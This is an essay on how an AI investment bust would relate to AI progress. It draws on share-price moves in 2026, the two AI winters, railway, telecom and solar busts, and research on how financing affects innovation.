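The fraction is the chance of a bust if AI is stalling divided by the chance of a bust if it isn't. If a bust would almost certainly follow a stall but hardly ever happens otherwise, the fraction is large and a bust is strong evidence of a stall. If investment often collapses for other reasons, the fraction is close to 1. If the chance of a bust is 90% with a stall and 45% without one, the fraction is 2, and someone who had put the chance of a stall at one in five should raise it to one in three after a bust.

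A fall in AI share prices is little evidence of a technical stall for someone who can already see good test results. Shares might fall because new models are disappointing, but a forecaster who has tried those models would already know that. The fall is useful only as evidence about what the tests miss, such as whether customers keep paying once the novelty wears off. That is more relevant to how quickly AI will change the economy than to how capable it will become.

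Anyone who would forecast a later date for AGI after a crash in AI shares should have forecast an earlier one when those shares were soaring, and moved the date by a similar amount if the price change was similarly informative. Few sceptics did, and they had good reasons. Investors copy one another, and many buy simply because prices are rising. Investors also copy one another when they sell, so the same caution applies to a crash.

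Some people go further and argue that a bubble would show that language models aren't a quick route to AGI, because if they were, AI companies would be worth whatever investors paid. The logic is valid, but the premise is doubtful because a technology can be worth trillions to its users while earning its makers very little. If several companies offer similar models, competition passes most of the benefit on to customers.

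Late income can also ruin an investor. A company that borrows $10 billion at 15% interest and gets its first income two years late owes about $13.2 billion by then. It may go bankrupt in 2028 even if its customers would have paid well in 2029.

A bust can both slow AI progress and be evidence about it, but these two effects tend not to be large at the same time. If a banking crisis starts the bust, developers lose compute they could have used well, but forecasters learn almost nothing about AI. Forecasters learn a lot from a bust that starts with a technical plateau, but the lost compute then slows progress less because extra compute had already stopped helping much. A forecaster who adds a long delay for lost money to another long delay for bad news is probably counting some of the same delay twice.

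### Do share prices follow AI progress?

Nvidia's shares fell by about 60% in 2022 as interest rates rose and demand for gaming chips slumped. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and released ChatGPT in November. An investor who took the falling price as a sign that AI was stalling would have been proved wrong within months. Nvidia had also lost more than half its value in late 2018, shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that wrote surprisingly fluent text.

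The share price falls of late 2026 were larger in dollar terms and came during even faster technical progress. On 29 October, Alphabet's main class of shares fell 12.6%, its worst day since it began trading more than 20 years ago, according to Fortune. The company had just reported slower growth than analysts expected.

AI contributed to the fall in Alphabet's shares. MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) reports that investors feared AI was hurting Google's ability to make money from searches. Growth in search revenue had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Cracks start to widen in AI boom* (2026). If people were asking chatbots questions instead of clicking on adverts, the shares fell partly because AI had become so useful, rather than because it was disappointing.

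Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.28%, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). They rose 31% the following Monday, after Jensen Huang, who had abruptly left as chief executive, got his job back, as 凤凰网 reports. AI's abilities did not change enough over that weekend to explain the rise. The shares fell another 8.3% on 4 December amid doubts about returns on AI investment, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off* (2026).

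On the day of the 14% drop, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. As Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026), this means the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> arithmetic operations. The next day, the Nasdaq 100 fell to 20% below its October record, a loss of more than $8.5 trillion.

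Share prices moved in the opposite direction from AI progress in November 2026. Investors may still have been acting reasonably, since a proof earns nothing directly and neither result made it easier for CoreWeave to pay its lenders.

Chip shares fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had fallen so much two months in a row (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Yet an index of chip shares was still 35.9% higher on 2 December than at the start of the year (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). AI's abilities also improved a lot over the year.

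David Cahn (2026), a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* on 30 November that "CapEx and AI are not the same thing", although investors had treated them as one. He thinks share prices fell because capital expenditure had reached unsustainable levels, with too many companies in the industry paying for one another's growth. Meanwhile, he saw AI's abilities improving sharply. His examples from the previous six months include designing chips and circuit boards, and doing battery research at the level of someone with a doctorate.

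Cahn has money at stake because he invests in young AI companies, and Sequoia has backed one of his examples, the battery maker Form Energy. He also says he sees evidence of progress six months to a year before the wider market does, which outsiders can't check. His pessimism about markets is easier to trust because it goes against his interests. He expects the falls in public markets to be only the beginning, and thinks many AI start-ups will have to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt. Many venture funds have already spent their budgets for 2026, so they may be unable to buy cheaply even if they believe in the technology.

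Cahn's earlier forecast, *AI in 2026*, was partly right. He predicted that data centres and AGI would be delayed and that AI adoption would speed up. Adoption did speed up and some data-centre capacity came late, but progress towards AGI was faster than many forecasters expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, brought forward his forecast date for the automated coder.

These episodes are evidence about share prices, not about a fall in spending. No investment bust followed the share-price fall of 2022, and none had begun by early December 2026. Ma reports that the five largest spenders were still expected to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. A sharp cut in their plans would be better evidence of a stall than any fall in their shares, because managers at companies such as Google and Meta can see their own unreleased models. But they might also cut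 their plans because they had run out of cash.

The autumn of 2026 also can't show how lower spending affects AI, because developers trained the models behind the November proofs on chips bought during the boom, and more chips were already on order. If companies cut their orders in 2027, AI progress might not slow noticeably until 2028. Someone looking back from 2030 could then see a bust and a stall close together and conclude that the technology had failed first. That conclusion would hold only if progress had slowed before companies cut their orders.

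## What happened to AI research in the two periods called winters

Funders have withdrawn from AI twice, from about 1974 to 1980 and again from 1987 into the 1990s. What we know about who lost money and what researchers did next fits badly with the usual account, in which researchers promised too much, the money ran out and research stopped. If that account is right, an investment bust today would probably stop research too.

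### Britain and the Lighthill report

In the 1960s a large grant from the Science Research Council, which funded university research, helped the University of Edinburgh set up a department of machine intelligence under Donald Michie. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) explains that by the early 1970s the council doubted that British AI research was delivering what it had promised. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, were also asking for expensive American computers. The council commissioned a report from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no expertise in AI.

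The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI and four replies. Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read handwriting. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted mainly of building robots that imitated people without doing any useful job.

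He thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though often less than people had expected, and that B had disappointed even more. He also argued that without B there would be no single field of AI. Automation would belong with computer science and control engineering, and brain models with biology and psychology. This argument threatened AI's claim to its own budget, however good the results in A and C were.

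The council had probably made up its mind already. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. In a 2023 *Communications of the ACM* column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Thomas Haigh goes further and writes that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing Michie's funding. Edinburgh's researchers were also quarrelling over administration and access to computers. Michie defended the department's work, but his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill.

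Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Good figures for the size of the cut are hard to find, but a later introduction to the Lighthill report describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. That loss of confidence ended with a 1982 review, which led to new funding under the government's Alvey programme.

British AI research shrank and some of it moved, but it continued. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974 and worked on computer vision there. The University of Edinburgh says it reorganised its department that year as the Department of Artificial Intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, trained in AI at Edinburgh during the 1970s.

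Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped Edinburgh's AI work flourish by sidelining Michie, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Two reviewers had just recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the department had been short of both.

### The American defence cuts

American AI depended even more heavily on one funder. The Pentagon's DARPA, then called ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, with few conditions.

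That changed when Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about the military's influence on universities, restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates the restriction to 1969, while Haigh dates the ban on ARPA's funding of other work to 1973. The law applied to every science the Pentagon funded.

AI funding fell less than the word "winter" suggests. According to the National Research Council, funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell after 1969, but DARPA officials began to demand interim reports and tangible results. In the mid-1970s, after its own panel raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, DARPA moved money from robotics to work with a clearer military purpose.

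The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) suffered most from this because it had committed heavily to robots. Peter Hart, one of its researchers, lost his project when the funding for robots ran out, but he stayed in AI and turned to expert systems. He made his name with PROSPECTOR, a program that helped geologists find mineral deposits.

Speech recognition is the clearest example of a cut whose size can be estimated. In 1971 ARPA, the US defence research agency, committed $3 million a year for five years to software that could understand continuous speech, and it intended to fund another five years afterwards. The software had to handle 1,000 words from a small group of speakers, without background noise. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest and may have exceeded the target, but nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test it. Some officials decided the project had failed, and ARPA cancelled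 the second five years. If those years would have cost as much as the first five, researchers lost about $15 million.

Work on speech continued at IBM, which paid for it from its profits. Two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, James and Janet Baker, moved there in 1975, and DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984. The technology had met its target, or come close, when DARPA stopped funding it. This is evidence against Erich Grunewald's view that the earlier winters came mainly from a lack of impressive results.

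### Was there a winter in the 1970s at all?

Haigh thinks the first period was not a winter for AI research. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. SIGART therefore grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and about 23% a year after it. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

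These figures make it very unlikely that people were abandoning AI in large numbers, but they are weak evidence about funding. Someone who lost a robotics grant in 1975 could easily have afforded to stay a member. SIGART's own bulletin described some of AI's supporters as a diffuse group of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that American colleges awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 in 1980–81, so some of SIGART's new members were probably students who had never applied for a grant.

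Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. This is weaker evidence, since critics of AI also use the phrase.

The work researchers did in those years is better evidence for his view. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford worked on MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections, from 1972 to 1980, nearly the same years as the supposed winter. It used about 600 rules and was right in 69% of a set of test cases, according to Defense Media Network. Seven AI textbooks came out between 1971 and 1977. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and two years later American researchers founded a national AI association.

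Haigh accepts that people at the elite laboratories may have suffered. They were also the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their bad decade came to be remembered as the whole field's. His argument is convincing for the United States but weaker for Britain, where the main funder did turn against the field. SIGART's membership is also a poor guide to what happened at Edinburgh.

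### The crash after 1987

Far more money went into AI in the 1980s, and most of it was private. Senator cites estimates of about $1 billion of commercial investment in AI in 1985. The US government spent $157 million on AI research that year, including spending on its Strategic Computing programme. If the $1 billion estimate is even roughly right, companies and their investors put in about six times as much as the government. Haigh nonetheless calls the boom a government-funded bubble, and fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project did help to start it.

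Some of this money went into Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors built to run the language Lisp. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, which was designed for handling lists of symbols, and ordinary computers ran it slowly. Firms such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold these machines, while Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to engineers of every kind.

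The makers of Lisp machines lost their market in the late 1980s to firms that sold more computers and could afford to improve them faster. Suppose a new processor costs $50 million to design. A firm that sells 5,000 machines has to add $10,000 to the price of each to recover the cost, while a firm that sells 100,000 has to add only $500. The larger firm can afford a new design sooner, and after a few designs its ordinary machine runs Lisp well enough at a much lower price. Investors in the Lisp machine makers lost money, but AI researchers could now buy cheaper computers.

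Expert systems failed instead because they took so much work to maintain. The best-known, XCON, chose the components for each computer that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But DEC had to update the rules whenever its products changed, and by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems.

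If DEC's roughly 60 specialists each cost $100,000 a year, it was spending about $6 million a year to save $40 million. A company that still needed 20 specialists but could save only $2 million a year would have broken even at best. A shortage of AI specialists had also driven up their wages. Most customers were more like the second company than DEC, and they stopped buying.

Senator adds that firms selling "shells", expert systems without any rules in them, had picked the wrong product. Most of the cost lay in collecting the knowledge, which customers still had to do themselves. Even when a system worked, it often automated only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed diseases didn't save doctors much time, because they spend most of their day on other things.

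The expert-system industry collapsed more slowly than is often said. Two of its leading firms, Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation, survived until other companies bought them in 1998 and 1999. In 1997 North American customers still spent about $250 million on expert systems. Many companies kept using the technology but called it "business logic." *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) is a thesis on the AI firms of the 1980s.

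DARPA also pulled back, dropping its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifting its attention from AI to high-performance computing. The first full year of the slump still looks surprisingly mild in the federal accounts, which the National Research Council reports in millions of dollars.

| US government spending on AI research | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, DARPA | 41 | 44 | 36 |
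| Basic research, rest of the Defense Department | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Basic research, civilian agencies | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |
| Applied research | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188 |
| Total | 252 | 257 | 274 |

DARPA cut its basic AI research by 18% in 1988, but civilian agencies more than made up for it. The data on this funding end too early to show the worst of the slump. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its remaining basic research on AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, roughly 45% after inflation. By 1996 the agency was also spending about $60 million a year on an applied programme in intelligent systems and software. Researchers could still find money for practical projects but would have found it much harder to fund purely theoretical work.

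### What happened to the researchers

Universities changed slowly. In *Between the Booms*, a later column in *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh reports no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. But grants became harder to win, which left graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with fewer opportunities. Researchers on short contracts often couldn't wait for funding to recover, as professors with permanent posts could. This loss is easy to miss because people who never got a research job have no publication record.

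Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. Research probably fell less than attendance did. By the mid-1980s the main American conference had started to feel like a trade show, and salespeople had no reason to attend once they had no products to sell. Some researchers also went to other conferences. The one now called NeurIPS, which specialised in neural networks, began in 1987 and eventually outgrew the older AI conferences.

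Another conference, founded in 1989, accepted only papers about AI systems already in use. It published 30 papers that year, 16 in 1993 and 18 in 1996. The number fell by almost half, but companies kept finding new uses for AI throughout the slump.

Experiences also differed between countries. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Technical progress during the slump

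Several ideas behind today's AI date from these years.

| Year | Advance | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Backpropagation reaches a wide audience through a paper in *Nature* | American universities |
| 1988 | Judea Pearl publishes his book on Bayesian networks | University of California |
| 1989 | Chris Watkins describes Q-learning | University of Cambridge |
| 1990 | A personal computer recognises continuous speech from 5,000 words | Dragon Systems |
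| 1992 | TD-Gammon plays backgammon at close to the best human level | IBM |
| 1996 | Neural networks read handwritten digits in commercial cheque-reading machines | Bell Labs and NCR |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov | IBM |

Backpropagation trains neural networks with several layers. It works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts each connection a little. Developers still train language models this way. Bayesian networks let a program reason with probabilities and update them as evidence arrives, whereas most earlier AI programs treated statements as true or false. Q-learning and TD-Gammon are examples of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. TD-Gammon learned backgammon largely by playing against itself.

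Statistical methods took over language processing in the same period. IBM's speech researchers used large collections of text to estimate how likely one word was to follow another, having stopped trying to write down the rules of English. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words. IBM applied similar methods to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 they were standard in the field.

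AI research didn't stop, but the table makes the cuts look less harmful than they were, partly because anyone compiling such a list knows which ideas later succeeded. The backpropagation paper also came out at the height of the boom, before funding was cut.

Much of this work never depended on the budgets that shrank. IBM and Bell Labs could draw on profits from other businesses. IBM didn't regard its speech research as AI, and the leading AI textbooks of the 1980s left out neural networks. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in expert systems made room for new ideas, so it may even have helped. The slump is therefore good evidence that a field can advance while its most fashionable branch collapses, but weaker evidence that researchers can do without money.

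Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. Their breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, 26 years after the *Nature* paper. More funding might have shortened the wait, but researchers also lacked the data and computing power to show what the method could do.

### Computers improved regardless

In the late 1970s the Bakers had a program at IBM that recognised speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but a mainframe took about an hour to decode one sentence. If the sentence took five seconds to say, the program was about 720 times too slow to keep up with the speaker. Closing that gap takes between nine and ten doublings in speed, or about 16 years at one doubling every 20 months.

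In late 1993 the Bakers, who by then had their own company, Dragon Systems, concluded that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous dictation. They released a program for it in 1997, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The close match with the calculation is partly luck, because a desktop computer isn't a mainframe and the software had also changed. But the Bakers could count on faster machines whether or not anyone was investing in AI.

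The same seems to be true of AI more widely. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. At the earlier rate, it would have grown about 12-fold from 1974 to 1980 and about 150-fold from 1987 to 1999. The estimate can't rule out a pause of a few years, because it comes from fitting one trend to a small number of systems spread over more than half a century. But the pre-2010 rate roughly matched the rate of improvement in computers generally, so there is little reason to expect a pause.

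Doubling every 20 months means growing about 1.5× a year. That would be a severe slowdown for a leading developer today, but researchers in the 1990s had never experienced faster growth.

### Grants then, customers now

AI research cost less in the 1970s than it does now, but computers were already the most contentious item in the budget. Edinburgh's demand for an American machine was one of the Science Research Council's worries before it called in Lighthill. In slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh lists the need for the fastest computers as something that twentieth-century AI and present-day AI have in common.

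The bigger change is in who pays for computers to improve. Banks, engineers and ordinary office workers bought most of the computers sold in the 1980s and 1990s, and AI researchers benefited from the progress those customers funded. An AI slump in 1990 therefore had almost no effect on how fast computers improved. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips and the largest data centres. If a slump in 2027 made them stop buying, chip makers would lose much of their reason to develop the next generation so quickly, and computers could improve more slowly.

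Laboratories would also find it harder to keep working with few resources. After 1987 a professor could continue with a salary, a few students and a workstation that got better every few years. Nobody can train a leading language model with those resources. The $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic used under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 is about six times what the US government spent on AI research in all of 1988, adjusted for inflation. University researchers could still discover new methods during a bust, as they did in the 1980s, but they would struggle to test them at the scale of leading models.

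However, AI companies now have something to sell. Haigh gives three reasons why AI was once so vulnerable to a change of mind in government: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had produced little with clear commercial potential. The first two are still true in 2026, but Anthropic alone took in $17 billion from customers in the third quarter. A developer with that much income doesn't need to persuade a research council to fund its work.

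Expert-system firms also lost customers. Their products worked, and some saved a great deal of money, but most buyers couldn't afford the specialists needed to maintain them. The same failure is unlikely today because anyone can give AI systems instructions in plain English and developers do most of the maintenance, but customers can still switch to a cheaper rival.

Public money also protected AI research better in the 1980s than it would now. When private investors lost interest in AI, the government was still paying for a large part of the research, and its total spending kept rising for at least a year. Government grants are now so small by comparison that the nearest equivalent is a company like Google, which can pay for AI out of its other profits, as IBM and Bell Labs once did.

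### Which kind of winter each period was

If a large fall in funding counts as a winter, Britain had one in the 1970s, and so did robotics at SRI. The United States as a whole probably didn't, because the agency that dominated AI funding kept paying its three main laboratories almost as much as before. The slump after 1987 fits this definition much better. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups and the Lisp machine industry disappeared, although federal research funding fell only later, and unevenly.

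AI capabilities seem to have kept improving in both periods. The field produced MYCIN and HARPY in the 1970s, and TD-Gammon and usable dictation software in the 1990s. But nobody then measured anything like a time horizon, so a slowdown of a few years could have gone unnoticed.

The strictest definition requires both a collapse in funding and years of stalled progress, and only expert systems after 1987 come close to meeting it. They lost their investors and never overcame their basic weaknesses. Anyone who equated AI with expert systems in 1990 would have thought that AI itself had stopped.

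## What earlier private investment busts did to the technologies they funded

Government decisions shaped both AI winters, so the winters are only a loose guide to what would happen if private investors withdrew from AI. People who expect AI to survive a bust often point to other expensive technologies that survived after private investors lost fortunes on them. Many British families lost their savings on railways in the 1840s, but the railways were still built. Internet use kept growing after the dot-com crash ruined many investors.

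Both examples are mainly about *adoption*, meaning how many people use a technology and how much they use it, rather than *technical progress*, meaning improvement in the best available version. A bust can speed up adoption by making equipment cheap and still slow technical progress, so evidence about one isn't enough to draw conclusions about the other.

### British railways after 1847

William Quinn, John Turner and the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who all study bubbles, were less optimistic than the Victorian historian John Francis, who thought that the madmen of the railway boom were the people who opposed it. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked the three about Francis's view.

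At its peak in 1847, railway investment came to more than 7% of Britain's GDP (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). The four largest AI spenders together forecast spending about $730 billion in 2026, a little over 2% of America's GDP.

| Year | Investment (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
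| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 | 2,045 |
| 1856 | 9.0 | 8,707 | 22.0 | 2,527 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Railway investment fell by 78% in five years while the network grew by 86%. Companies kept building after shareholders lost their enthusiasm because a finished line would earn at least a small return, while a half-built one would earn nothing. They opened 1,400 miles of line in 1848, the year after spending peaked.

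The railway network's growth eventually slowed, from about 18% a year between 1843 and 1847 to 13% a year over the next five years and only 4.5% a year from 1852 to 1860. Companies also abandoned many of their plans. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new line during the mania, but companies had built only about 4,000 of them by the early 1850s, according to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

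Railway use grew throughout the bust. Revenue rose by 79% between 1847 and 1852, although revenue per mile didn't regain its 1845 level until 1856. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country mechanically but "great failures" commercially. Annual investment stayed far below its 1847 peak until another railway boom in the 1860s.

Technical progress is harder to measure than mileage, but engineers kept improving the railways while investment was low. In 1857 the Midland Railway tried steel rails at Derby, where they lasted many times as long as iron ones. By about 1860 engineers had redesigned fireboxes so that locomotives could burn coal instead of more expensive coke. Railway companies could pay for such work out of fares and freight charges. We can't tell whether the same improvements would have come sooner if investment had stayed high.

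An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, ended better for investors. Investment fell by 56% between 1839 and 1843, while the network more than doubled. Share prices had collapsed early on, but people who held their shares into the mid-1840s did better than they would have with government bonds. Odlyzko thinks this may be the only investment mania of that size that succeeded. Its success also made the next mania worse, because investors in the 1840s remembered that the doubters had been wrong.

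### Telecoms and the internet after 2000

In the late 1990s, executives at WorldCom, which ran a large part of the internet's main network, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would be growth of about 12.6× a year. Measurements by Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman suggested that it was roughly doubling every year. Over three years, traffic would grow to about 2,000 times its starting level at WorldCom's rate, and to about eight times at the rate they measured.

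Odlyzko estimates that companies building for the higher rate spent about $100 billion on long-distance fibre in the United States. European mobile operators spent roughly €100 billion on licences for 3G, the third generation of mobile networks. The licence money went to governments, so it bought no equipment.

American telecoms companies then cut their capital expenditure from almost $120 billion in 2000 to under $60 billion in 2003, according to their trade association, USTelecom. In 2022 they still spent only about $102 billion, even before adjusting for inflation. If recovery means a return to the old level of spending, the industry had not recovered after more than 20 years.

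People who used the internet would hardly have noticed the dot-com bust. The number of people online grew from about 400 million in 2000 to a billion in 2005 and two billion in 2010. The bust probably helped, because newcomers could buy fibre at bargain prices and use it for decades, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* points out. A company offering free online video in 2005 needed cheap bandwidth, which the bust had provided, and did not need a better kind of fibre.

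The best optical equipment improved more slowly than internet use grew. By the late 1990s, commercial systems could send 10 gigabits a second on each colour of light in a fibre, but 100-gigabit systems came into use only around 2010. The delay was partly because faster signals blur more over long distances. But operators with miles of unused fibre also had little reason to buy equipment that sent more data through each strand. A glut can therefore slow technical progress even while it speeds up adoption.

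The bust also affected some of the best industrial laboratories. Bell Labs had funded neural-network research through the AI slump of the 1980s. By 2001 it belonged to the equipment maker Lucent, which cut more than half its staff during the bust. AT&T had kept some of the researchers in its own laboratory, which also made large cuts. Two leading figures in machine learning, Yann LeCun and Vladimir Vapnik, left that laboratory in 2002. Both continued their work elsewhere, but a laboratory that depends on its parent's profits is vulnerable when a bust hits the parent.

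### Clean energy after 2008

Venture capital firms put more than $25 billion into clean-energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it, according to a study by Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and Francis O'Sullivan for the MIT Energy Initiative. Yearly venture investment in the sector fell from about $5 billion in 2008 to about $2 billion in 2013 and took roughly a decade to recover. The best-known failure was Solyndra, a Californian maker of tube-shaped solar panels, which went bankrupt in 2011 owing the US government about half a billion dollars.

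Solar power boomed despite the bust. Global solar capacity grew from about 15 gigawatts in 2008 to about 100 in 2012 and about 600 by the end of 2019. The price of solar panels fell from around $4 per watt in 2008 to around 80 cents in 2012.

Much of that fall in price came from a collapse in the price of purified silicon and from manufacturers who had built too many factories and were selling at a loss, rather than from technical progress. Over several decades, the price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time total production has doubled. Going from 15 to 100 gigawatts takes about 2.7 doublings, which would have brought the price down only to about $2.20. The efficiency of panels is a better measure of the technology. Typical new panels turned about 15% of sunlight into electricity in 2010 and about 20% a decade later, which is steady improvement but far less than a fivefold gain.

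Solar power is weak evidence that a technology can do without investment, because it never lost most of its funding. Venture capital was a small part of the total. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power, and Chinese manufacturers, with help from state banks, built factories to meet the demand for panels. The start-ups that failed had mostly bet on alternatives that lost out to the ordinary silicon panel.

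### How much innovation a bust destroys

None of these cases shows what people would have invented if funding had continued. Economists have tried to find out by comparing companies, or periods, with easier and harder access to finance.

Spending on research and development (R&D) in the United States boomed in the 1990s. Easier finance for young companies can explain most of that boom, according to *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009). The study covered American companies in seven high-technology industries, including drugs, software and electronic components, from 1990 to 2004. Young companies spent more on R&D when they had more cash coming in or sold more shares, while mature companies hardly responded to either. The study controlled for lasting differences between companies and for good and bad years in each industry, to separate the effect of money from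 the effect of better opportunities.

If young companies do 30% of an industry's research and cut it by half in a bust, while mature companies maintain theirs, the industry loses 15% of its research. AI could lose much more, because several of its leading developers are young, including OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (2021). Google and Microsoft are more like the mature companies in the data, which maintained their research.

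Hall and Lerner (2009), in *Financing R&D and Innovation*, urge caution about this line of research. Companies that spend more on research when cash comes in may be short of finance, or may be responding to the same good news about demand that brought in the cash. Errors in measuring cash flow can also make its effect look more certain than it is.

The financial crisis of 2008 offers a cleaner test, because some companies happened to have large debts falling due that year. Companies with more debt to refinance relative to their cash cut R&D more, and nearly all the cuts were to research rather than product development. NBER's *Financial Stress Can Squeeze the ‘R’ Out of R&D* reports that over the next three to five years, the more exposed companies' patents fell by 6–7%, too small a difference to rule out chance, but citations to their patents fell by 16–19%. Counting patents alone could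 therefore have missed most of the damage. An AI developer in a similar position might keep releasing products on schedule while dropping the experiments needed for products three years later.

Start-ups funded in a boom tend to be riskier than those funded in a slump, but more valuable if they succeed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. They compared start-ups funded in busy quarters, when many others also got their first funding, with those funded in quiet ones. Moving from a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a busy one (the 75th) raised the chance of bankruptcy from 20% to 35%. Among companies that went public, it also raised the valuation by $54 million, against an average of about $300 million. The companies from busy quarters that went public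 also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors take bigger risks when money is plentiful. Carelessness alone should not have made investors' successes in booms better than usual. New inventions might attract both money and risk-taking, so the researchers looked for changes in the supply of money that were unrelated to inventions. They used the sums that buyout funds, which mostly buy established companies, had raised one to two years earlier. Pension funds and universities tend to give money to buyout and venture funds at the same time, whatever start-ups are doing. With this measure, the effect of plentiful money on risk-taking remained and was larger.

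The number of start-ups that go bankrupt is therefore a poor measure of the damage a bust does. Many of those companies were long shots that investors expected to fail. The greater loss is the long shots that nobody funds in the following years, a few of which would have been very good.

Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, studied the effect of recessions using 2.68 million American patents issued between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the number of early-stage venture deals fell by about 30%, while late-stage deals hardly changed. Venture-backed companies also produced a smaller share of patents. Their patents were about 2.5 times as likely as others to be among the 1% most cited in normal times, but only twice as likely in recessions. The decline came entirely from early-stage companies.

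Their figures allow a rough estimate of the damage. Out of 100,000 patents in normal times, about 3,600 would come from venture-backed companies, and about 90 of those would be in the top 1%. In a recession, those numbers would fall to about 3,400 and 68. The companies would lose 22 of their top patents, or about a quarter, but that is only about 2% of the 1,000 patents in the top 1%. The estimate is probably low, because the drop from 3,600 to 3,400 excludes the part explained by the fall in venture investment. The method also can't show whether the best patents as a whole got worse, since every month has a top 1%, however poor its patents are.

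Howell and colleagues found no sign that individual companies became less inventive in recessions. Recessions instead changed which companies got money. Start-ups that had raised funds in the six months before a recession were largely protected, presumably because they still had cash. This suggests that an AI bust would do more harm to people with unproven ideas than to a developer that already has tens of billions of dollars in the bank. But late-stage companies in these data typically needed tens of millions of dollars, while a leading AI developer needs more money for chips than any venture fund could provide.

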